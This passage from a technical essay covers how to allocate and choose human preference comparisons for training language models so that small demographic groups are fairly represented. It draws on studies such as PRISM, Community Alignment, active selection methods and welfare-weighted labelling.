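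With a single pooled reward, the number of comparisons a group supplies also affects its influence. If each group in the example supplies 500, the minority provides half of the data. To restore the population shares, the developer would have to count each minority comparison 0.2 times and each majority comparison 1.8 times. Giving extra weight to a group with only 20 comparisons can increase its influence, but it can't reduce the noise in those comparisons. Rolf and colleagues found that such methods helped most when a group's share of the data was very small, but less than a better allocation would have.

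Weighting also lets the developer use cheap data from an unrepresentative source. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, give an example in which 25% of a state's adults are physically active, and researchers have $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index. A rural clinic has the same share of active patients as the state but charges $2 per person. An urban clinic charges $1, but 80% of its patients are active. The best plan is to measure 424 rural and 152 urban patients, average the active and inactive groups separately, and combine the averages with weights of 25% and 75% respectively. By their measure of effective sample size, these 576 people are equivalent to about 529 drawn from the state at random, compared with 500 if all the money goes to the rural clinic.

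If a comparison from group $m$ costs $k_m$, the two-thirds rule becomes $n_m \propto (w_mc_m/k_m)^{2/3}$, so the developer collects fewer comparisons from groups whose comparisons cost more. The rule for minimising the largest error still makes $n_m$ proportional to $c_m^2$, and higher costs only reduce the total number of comparisons the budget buys.

### Collecting data on demand

The rules so far set each group's number of comparisons in advance. *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) studies a learner that decides during training which group to sample next. The learner looks for one predictor whose largest error over $k$ groups is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

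One approach is to learn the predictor through a game between two algorithms. One improves the predictor, and the other puts more weight on groups where the predictor does badly. Each update to the predictor uses one example from the weighted mix of groups, so those groups supply more of the data. Each update to the weights uses one example from every group, but the learner can reuse those examples.

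If $H$ is the set of candidate predictors, the total number of examples is of order

$$\frac{\log|H| + k\log(k/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that about $(d+k)/\epsilon^2$ examples in total, ignoring logarithms, are enough to learn one predictor for $k$ groups from a class with complexity $d$. Earlier methods that collected all the data in one batch needed about $k$ times as many examples as it takes to learn a predictor for one group. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 100$, the total is $1{,}100/\epsilon^2$, compared with $100{,}000/\epsilon^2$ if every group had to supply enough data to learn the predictor by itself.

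These savings don't carry over to learning a reward for each party. If two groups have opposite preferences between A and B, a shared predictor that ignores the group can't beat random guessing on its worst group. Random guessing therefore meets the learner's target without showing which group prefers A.

If the developer lets the predictor use the party label, and each of $M$ parties may have its own $d$ weights, the complexity grows from $d$ to about $Md$, which again multiplies the number of comparisons needed by $M$. Shared features reduce this number only to the extent that the parties actually share them.

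Comparisons also contain less information about policies than labelled examples do about predictors. One labelled picture can be used to check every candidate predictor on that picture, but a comparison of two responses may provide no information about policies that give other responses.

Even when the goal is a shared predictor, more data from a group may not help that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained image and text classifiers on datasets of fixed size while varying one group's share from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on their images. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. They attribute the difference to how far apart the pretrained model places examples with the same label from different groups.

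This finding gives little reason to skip a group when collecting preferences. An X-ray shows the same condition whatever the patient's age, but two groups can give opposite labels to the same pair of responses. Such groups would be far apart by Alloula and colleagues' measure, because each group chooses the responses that the other rejects.

Full on-demand sampling also requires the developer to return to annotators many times, but two batches may provide some of the benefit. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a method that combines a language model's predictions with a limited number of human labels. In a simulation with 10,000 items, 90% from one group and 10% from another, the method used a first batch of human labels to decide where to collect the rest. It did better than uniform sampling when the human labels covered at least 20%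 of the items. The size of the first batch hardly mattered, as long as it used less than half of the labeling budget.

### How finely to divide people

Every additional group increases the data needed. Five age bands, two genders, six religions and ten regions make 600 combinations, which require 960,000 comparisons at 1,600 each. If the developer instead treats the 23 categories as overlapping groups, each comparison counts towards four of them, but a disagreement between, say, young and old members of one religion can go unnoticed.

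Merging groups, like pooling their comparisons, reduces random error but introduces a permanent one. Suppose a group of $n$ comparisons consists of $K$ equally large subgroups, whose true values for a policy typically differ from the group's average by $\Delta$. If the developer merges them, the typical error for a subgroup is about $\sqrt{\Delta^2 + c^2/n}$. If the developer splits them, it is $c\sqrt{K/n}$. Splitting is more accurate when

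$$n > (K-1)\left(\frac{c}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $c = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, dividing the group in two starts to help after 100 comparisons, and dividing it into ten starts to help after 900. Below those numbers, merging is better on average, though it may still hurt a subgroup with unusual preferences.

The developer usually doesn't know $\Delta$ in advance. Recording people's attributes in detail lets the developer merge or split groups later, whereas without those details the groups can only be merged. According to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), public preference datasets rarely include demographic information as detailed as PRISM's.

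How the developer divides people into groups can also change the welfare function. Zhong and colleagues take the set of parties as given and weight them equally, so each party's weight depends on how many groups the developer draws. If there is one majority group and one minority group, each has a weight of 1/2. Splitting the majority into nine groups reduces the minority's weight to 1/10, although nobody's preferences have changed. With population weights, splitting a group leaves utilitarian welfare unchanged. Under egalitarian welfare, splitting can reveal a badly served subgroup that the merged group's average had hidden.

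### Who does the extra labelling

If the pool of annotators mirrors the population, oversampling a small group means more work for each of its members. In the example with a 90% majority, equal sampling requires nine times as many comparisons from each minority annotator as from each majority annotator. The two-thirds rule requires about twice as many, because with equal $c_m$ the ratio of comparisons per annotator is the cube root of the ratio of the groups' sizes. For a group with a 1% share, the ratios are 99 under equal sampling and 4.6 under the two-thirds rule.

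Asking the same few people for more labels also provides less information than the count suggests. The bounds treat a group's comparisons as independent, but answers from one person tend to be more alike than answers from different members. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by $1 + (b-1)\rho$, where $b$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If $\rho$ is 0.05, 1,600 comparisons are equivalent to about 179 independent ones when ten people supply 160 each, and to about 1,100 when 160 people supply ten each. Recruiting more members is therefore better for accuracy than giving existing annotators more work, and it is also better for the annotators.

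Recruitment can also harm the group it targets. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can subject people to undue surveillance or bypass their consent, and a small group's members may be easy to identify from a few recorded attributes. They also suggest that if the best allocation for a group is far above its population share, the developer should investigate why. The features may describe the majority's concerns well but the small group's badly. If so, better features would help more than asking the group's members for thousands of extra labels.

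## Which responses should small groups be asked to compare?

A small group should compare responses that differ in the features the final policy might change. Some of these should be responses that language models rarely write by default. More labels can't make up for a poor choice of responses. Suppose a group labels the same pair 1,000 times, and the second reply has one more unit of detail than the first but the same religious content. With detail as the first feature, the data covariance is

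$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is the same after one label as after 1,000. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the weight on detail is about 0.07, but the labels contain no information about the weight on religious content. The coverage coefficient for a policy that adds religious content is still infinite.

However many people label them, $k$ different pairs can cover at most $k$ independent directions in feature space. A reward with 1,000 features would need at least 1,000 different pairs to cover every direction. A pessimistic method only needs to cover the direction from the reference policy to the target policy, and the most direct way to do that is to compare responses from the two policies. If the feature difference in every comparison exactly equals the feature difference between the two policies, the coverage coefficient is 1, even though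 the data cover no other direction.

### Choosing candidates before the rewards are known

This advice is circular because the target policy maximises true welfare, which depends on rewards that the developer can estimate only after collecting the data. For example, a developer who doesn't know that a group would like religious replies has no reason to show that group any.

A developer can get around this by starting with comparisons that vary in many directions, estimating the rewards, and using the estimates to choose later comparisons. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) suggests drawing the first batch from a range of topics and annotators. The developer can then check the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, a version of the data covariance that also accounts for how informative each label is. A value near zero means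 some direction still has almost no coverage.

Members of the group can also write candidate responses. Zhang and colleagues tried this in an exploratory study with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants judged prepared responses to ten prompts and could describe an alternative if none suited them. They then wrote their preferred responses to four more prompts. The researchers used the answers to decide which differences in values to study in their larger survey.

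*CommunityBench* (2026) takes its candidate responses from comments in Reddit communities. Its selection procedure favours comments that are relevant to the request but unlike those already chosen. It also mixes popular with unpopular comments and positive with negative ones. Such comments can express views a developer would not have anticipated, although the people who post most may not be typical of their community.

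Comparing every candidate with the same reference response reduces the number of pairs a group must judge. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but only nine include the reference. The developer can compare any two of the other responses by subtracting one's estimated advantage over the reference from the other's. If those estimates are equally accurate and independent, the error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times the error of either estimate.

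### What PRISM's participants compared

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They included samples of 300 people from the UK and the US, matched to quotas for age, gender and ethnicity (*PRISM-X*, 2026). The sample as a whole still has too many White, Western and educated people.

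The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations, with two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own opening prompts and scored replies from up to four of 21 language models. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, and at each later turn the participant scored two replies from that model. According to Zhang and colleagues, the median participant judged 19 sets of replies.

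PRISM contains 27,172 sets of replies, but only the 8,011 from opening turns compared different models. In the rest, about 70%, all the replies came from one model. Kirk and colleagues found that these replies were more alike in style and content than replies from different models, and that people gave them closer scores. A developer who counts all the sets equally will overestimate how much they can learn about a small group from the data.

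A group that makes up 1% of PRISM's sample has 15 members, who opened about 80 conversations in total. Because they chose their own prompts, two members rarely judged the same replies. Occasionally several participants asked the same question, as when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question still preferred different replies, so differences in topic don't explain all the disagreement in PRISM.

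Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 people choosing one of the 21 models for everyone. In the US sample, an all-white panel appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative panel did, but its choice left non-white people worse off.

### Getting models to write the missing responses

Sampling from many models didn't give PRISM's participants a full range of values to choose from. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the values expressed in the 21 models' English replies matched only 41% of people's preference scores. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their word choice more random, did not reliably make the values more varied.

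The remedy is to have one model write all four replies together, using the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The researchers call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. This method raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%, and the share with a reply expressing survival values from 30% to 53%.

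A rough calculation shows how much this helps. If a model writes each reply independently and a set of four has a 15% chance of including a traditional reply, each reply has about a 4% chance of being traditional. Raising the chance per set to 60% would take about 23 replies. Only 7.7% of pairs would include exactly one traditional reply, which gives a covariance entry of 0.077 and a coverage coefficient of 3.6 for a policy that adds traditional values. If every pair contrasted a traditional reply with a secular one, the coefficient would be 1, and the group would need only one-thirteenth as many comparisons for the same error.

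To test whether the variety matters for training, Zhang and colleagues prepared three sets of replies to PRISM's prompts. One set contained independent samples from a single Llama model, another PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and the third deliberately varied replies from the same Llama model. GPT-4o labelled which reply better expressed a chosen value, and the researchers trained models on those labels.

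Fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the originals only about half the time when trained on independent samples, even from 21 models, but about 70–90% of the time when trained on varied replies. This shows that models can learn a preference from varied replies when they fail to learn it from independent samples. But because the same GPT-4o judge supplied the labels and scored the results, the experiment doesn't show that people who hold those values would prefer the trained model.

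The researchers then collected a new dataset, Community Alignment, using varied candidate replies. Annotators chose the best of four replies to each prompt. The researchers supplied some of the prompts, and the annotators wrote the others.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603 from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Sets of replies judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
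| Median sets per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Replies at the first turn | Up to four, from different models | Three varied replies and one default reply |
| Prompts with at least ten annotators | None | 2,582 |

Community Alignment also includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity for all five countries, with 2,215 people in total. However, a person's country is a poor predictor of the preferences that the varied replies were meant to reveal. In the survey, the two value dimensions explained large differences between people in the same country but little of the difference between countries. A developer who treats each country as one party would average away most of this disagreement.

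A default reply provides a common reference, but people may choose it often. In the survey, Americans chose the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Each of those choices shows that the person preferred the default to three alternatives, but not which alternative they liked best. Asking which of the remaining replies they like best would provide that information.

How varied the candidates are also depends on what the model writing them treats as a diverse set of values. Even with the new instruction, 40% of the sets contained no traditional reply. A reply written to represent a small religious group may also be a stereotype that the group's members dislike. If they reject it, the developer might wrongly conclude that they prefer secular replies, so it's worth having members check or rewrite the candidates before anyone labels them.

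### Asking about the least-covered directions

Once there are enough varied candidates, the developer can choose which pairs to show to whom. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) combines existing data from similar users and then collects extra comparisons from one user. That user could also be a group with a single reward function.

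Their method estimates each user's reward weights $\hat\theta_u$ and a margin of error $\text{CI}_u$, which depends on the worst-covered direction in the user's data. It merges the data of users $u$ and $v$ if

$$\lVert\hat\theta_u-\hat\theta_v\rVert < \hat\gamma-\alpha(\text{CI}_u+\text{CI}_v)$$

The threshold $\hat\gamma$ limits how different merged users can be, and a larger $\alpha$ makes merging more cautious. Let $M$ be the sum of $zz^\top$ over the merged comparisons plus a small regularisation term, where $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The method then asks the user about the available pair with the largest value of

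$$z^\top M^{-1}z$$

which is high when the responses differ in directions that the data cover poorly. It updates $M$ after each answer and repeats the process.

The earlier example had 9,900 comparisons about detail and 100 about religious content. The next 1,000 questions would all be about religious content, which would cut the error on the weight for religious content by a factor of 3.3. Another 1,000 comparisons in the original proportions would cut it by only about 5%. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues prove more generally that if $d^*$ directions have far less data than the rest, $N$ selected comparisons raise the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ by at least $N/d^*$, rounded down.

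The proof assumes that the available pairs can differ in every direction. If no candidate reply has religious content, for example, the method can't collect preferences about it. The rule also doesn't account for whether a direction matters to the target policy, so with hundreds of features, a small group may spend much of its time on irrelevant comparisons.

Merging gives little help to a user whose comparisons never vary in some direction. Under the theorem's conditions, this user's margin of error is above 7, while two users' weights can differ by at most 2 because weight vectors have length at most 1. Any threshold low enough to guarantee that the method merges only users with identical preferences will therefore leave this user unmerged. This prevents a false match, but the user gets no benefit from anyone else's data.

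A looser threshold risks merging users with different preferences, and this mistake can affect which comparisons the method collects next. Suppose the method merges a small group that likes religious replies with a large group that is indifferent to them. If the large group has compared many religious and secular replies, the merged data seem to cover religious content well. The method then gives low priority to collecting the small group's comparisons on the feature where the two groups differ. In the error bound, wrongly merged data add a bias term proportional to $\hat\gamma\sqrt{N_W}$, where $N_W$ is the number of comparisons from users with different preferences.

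One test of the method used people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The method started with 20% of the data and then selected 500 more comparisons. It did 57.5% better than a method that added random comparisons to the same starting data, and 87.6% better than active selection without starting data. On synthetic data, the improvements were 18.0% and 58.7%.

These results support choosing comparisons deliberately, but they don't show what happens to people with little data. The Reddit dataset has 76 annotators, some with as few as two labels, and the test included only the 42 with more than 1,000. Each user started with about 200 comparisons for 768 features, too few to cover them all. To merge any users, the experiment must have used smaller margins or a looser threshold than the guarantee against wrong merging allows.

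### Choosing the annotator as well as the pair

Liu, Shi and Sun select the annotator and the conversation together. They assume that everyone has the same reward function but that some annotators choose the better response more consistently. Annotator $j$ has a rationality parameter $\beta$ for each topic, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses $\beta$ times the reward difference. At each step, their rule picks the pair and annotator that most increase the determinant of the information matrix $H$. This is equivalent to choosing the largest value of

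$$\beta^2\,p(1-p)\; z^\top H^{-1}z$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers one of the responses. The term $z^\top H^{-1}z$ again favours poorly covered directions, and $\beta^2p(1-p)$ measures how much this annotator's label would reveal. For two responses with a reward difference of 1, it takes these values:

| Rationality $\beta$ | Chance of choosing the better response | Information $\beta^2p(1-p)$ |
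|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

An annotator who almost always chooses the better response reveals little about how much better it is. For this reason, the most rational annotator isn't always the most informative, as Liu, Shi and Sun prove. By the same calculation, making two responses differ more along one direction makes each label more informative until people choose the better one about 92% of the time, and less informative after that.

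The shared reward function is a serious problem for a small group with different values. Suppose most people prefer secular replies and the group prefers religious ones. Rationality can't be negative, so the model fits the group's choices best when the group's rationality is set near zero. The method then treats the group's real preference as random noise and rarely selects its members for labelling. If a member's rationality is $\beta = 0.2$, their label counts for one-twentieth as much as a label from someone with $\beta = 1$. The rule therefore favours annotators whose preferences the model already describes well.

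The researchers tested dual selection on pairs from PRISM's opening turns, dividing annotators into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics. After choosing 5,000 comparisons, they used the fitted reward to pick the best of the two to four replies to each prompt. With comparisons chosen in batches of 50, the selected replies had an average human score of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for random selection. With batches of 100, the scores were 69.8 and 69.3. Selecting only the conversations, with random annotators, gave about 68.4 at both batch sizes, which was worse than choosing both at random.

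The gain from dual selection is statistically significant but small, and it is averaged over all participants, so it could rise while results for a small group got worse. The method's pessimistic error bound also has a single coverage term for the shared reward, so the bound does not apply to any group whose reward is different. A developer could adapt the rule by fitting a separate reward to each group and using each group's own information matrix.

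### Weighting questions by welfare

The selection rule in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes into account how benefits are distributed. A language model first predicts how each *persona*, a person described by a written profile, would label every pair in a fixed pool. The developer can then buy true labels for some pairs and use the model's predictions for the rest.

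The value of buying persona $i$'s label on pair $j$ is approximately

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\times w_i\times(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

Here $M$ is the number of prompts, and $s_{ij}$ estimates the squared error in the model's prediction. The welfare weight $w_i$ can favour a chosen group. $U_i$ measures the overall accuracy of the persona's labels, with a maximum of 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. When $\rho$ is below 1, the last factor gives priority to personas whose labels are less accurate. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\rho = -5$, an equal improvement counts about twice as much for a persona with $U_i = 0.75$ as for one with $U_i = 0.9$.

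The true labels are unknown until they are bought, so the method estimates $s_{ij}$ from the average prediction of three other language models. If the main model predicts a 90% chance that a persona prefers one reply and the others average 30%, the estimated error is 0.57. If the others also average 90%, it is 0.09.

In the main experiments, the researchers collected 20% of the labels for synthetic personas from four regions. The table shows the accuracy measure $U_i$, as a percentage, for the African personas. The target group is a random 10% of the personas.

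| Selection rule | Average | Lowest 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Pairs with the most certain predictions | 82.9 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Welfare-aware, equal weights, $\rho = 1$ | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Welfare-aware, double weight for target group, $\rho = -5$ | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Choosing the pairs the model was most certain about did worse than random selection on every measure in all four regions. This uses the budget on preferences the model already predicts confidently. Welfare-aware selection did best on every measure.

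Giving one group priority can worsen results for others. With $\rho = 1$, doubling the target group's weight raised its accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points, but it also directed more than a third of the budget to 10% of the people and lowered results for the average and worst-served personas. Setting $\rho$ to −5 reduced those losses, but the target group gained less.

The researchers then trained policies on the mixed labels. With double weight for the target group and $\rho = -5$, these policies gained 75–86% of the average improvement in preference prediction that a full set of true labels would have brought. The welfare settings made little difference after training. In a comparison of four settings in two regions, each accuracy measure varied by at most 0.13 percentage points. Choosing labels that corrected the model's errors mattered more than deciding whose errors to correct first.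 That might not hold for a real small group, because the personas were synthetic and the random target group had no distinctive preferences.

Ding and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for the *estimated* welfare, which can be badly wrong if all the language models mispredict a group's preferences in the same way. Suppose they all predict a 90% chance that members prefer a reply, but the true chance is 10%. The estimated error is 0.09, while the true expected error is 0.73, so the method is unlikely to ask members about that reply. Random checks of a small group's labels would protect against this, because they don't depend on the models' predictions.

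The method also can't fill gaps in the candidate responses. Its accuracy measure covers only the pairs in the pool, so a group that has seen only secular replies would score a perfect 1 once the developer had bought all its labels, even though its preferences about religious replies would still be unknown. Welfare weights can direct more questions to a small group, but those questions improve coverage only if the pool contains responses that differ in ways that matter to the group.

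### Disagreement within a group and wrong group labels

Members of a group may have different preferences even though they share a label, so choosing the right responses to compare may not be enough. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define and check a population, without assuming that its members share one viewpoint. To find out whether they do, several members have to judge the same responses.

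Community Alignment makes this possible for large groups, since 2,582 of its prompts have at least ten annotators. But if annotators are drawn at random from the population, it takes 200 annotators on average to get ten from a group with a 5% share. A developer can instead give every member of a small group the same short list of pairs, and vary the remaining pairs to improve coverage.

Disagreement can also distort the choice of comparisons. If members split evenly over a pair, the next label remains as uncertain as a coin toss even after thousands of answers, so a rule that selects uncertain labels may keep choosing that pair or similar ones. Rules based on $z^\top M^{-1}z$ avoid this because the value falls with each answer, but they estimate only the group's average weights and so don't detect the split.

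Results for the whole population can hide these problems after training. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by direct preference optimisation on PRISM and on Community Alignment's English data, then measured how strongly it favoured the responses that people had chosen. On both datasets, education groups with less data tended to have weaker results, which the overall average concealed. The test used only 425 comparisons from each dataset, so the figures for the smallest groups are imprecise.

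Errors in recorded membership harm small groups most. Suppose 1,000 annotators include 20 members of a group, and the records wrongly place 2% of the other 980 in it. The recorded group then contains about 20 outsiders along with the 20 real members. If members have a reward difference of 1 between two replies and outsiders have a difference of −1, the combined choices split evenly and the group appears indifferent. Wrongly placing 2% of the 20 members in the majority would add less than one person to it.

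As with pooled rewards, more comparisons only shrink the confidence set around the wrong value, and the pessimistic guarantee no longer applies to that group.

Records of annotators' group membership can be wrong. Kirk and colleagues found that some participants' country details on Prolific were out of date or incorrect, and they asked about country of birth and residence again in the PRISM survey. Asking small-group annotators to confirm their membership takes little effort. Removing people because their choices look unusual for the group is riskier, since it would also remove members who really disagree.
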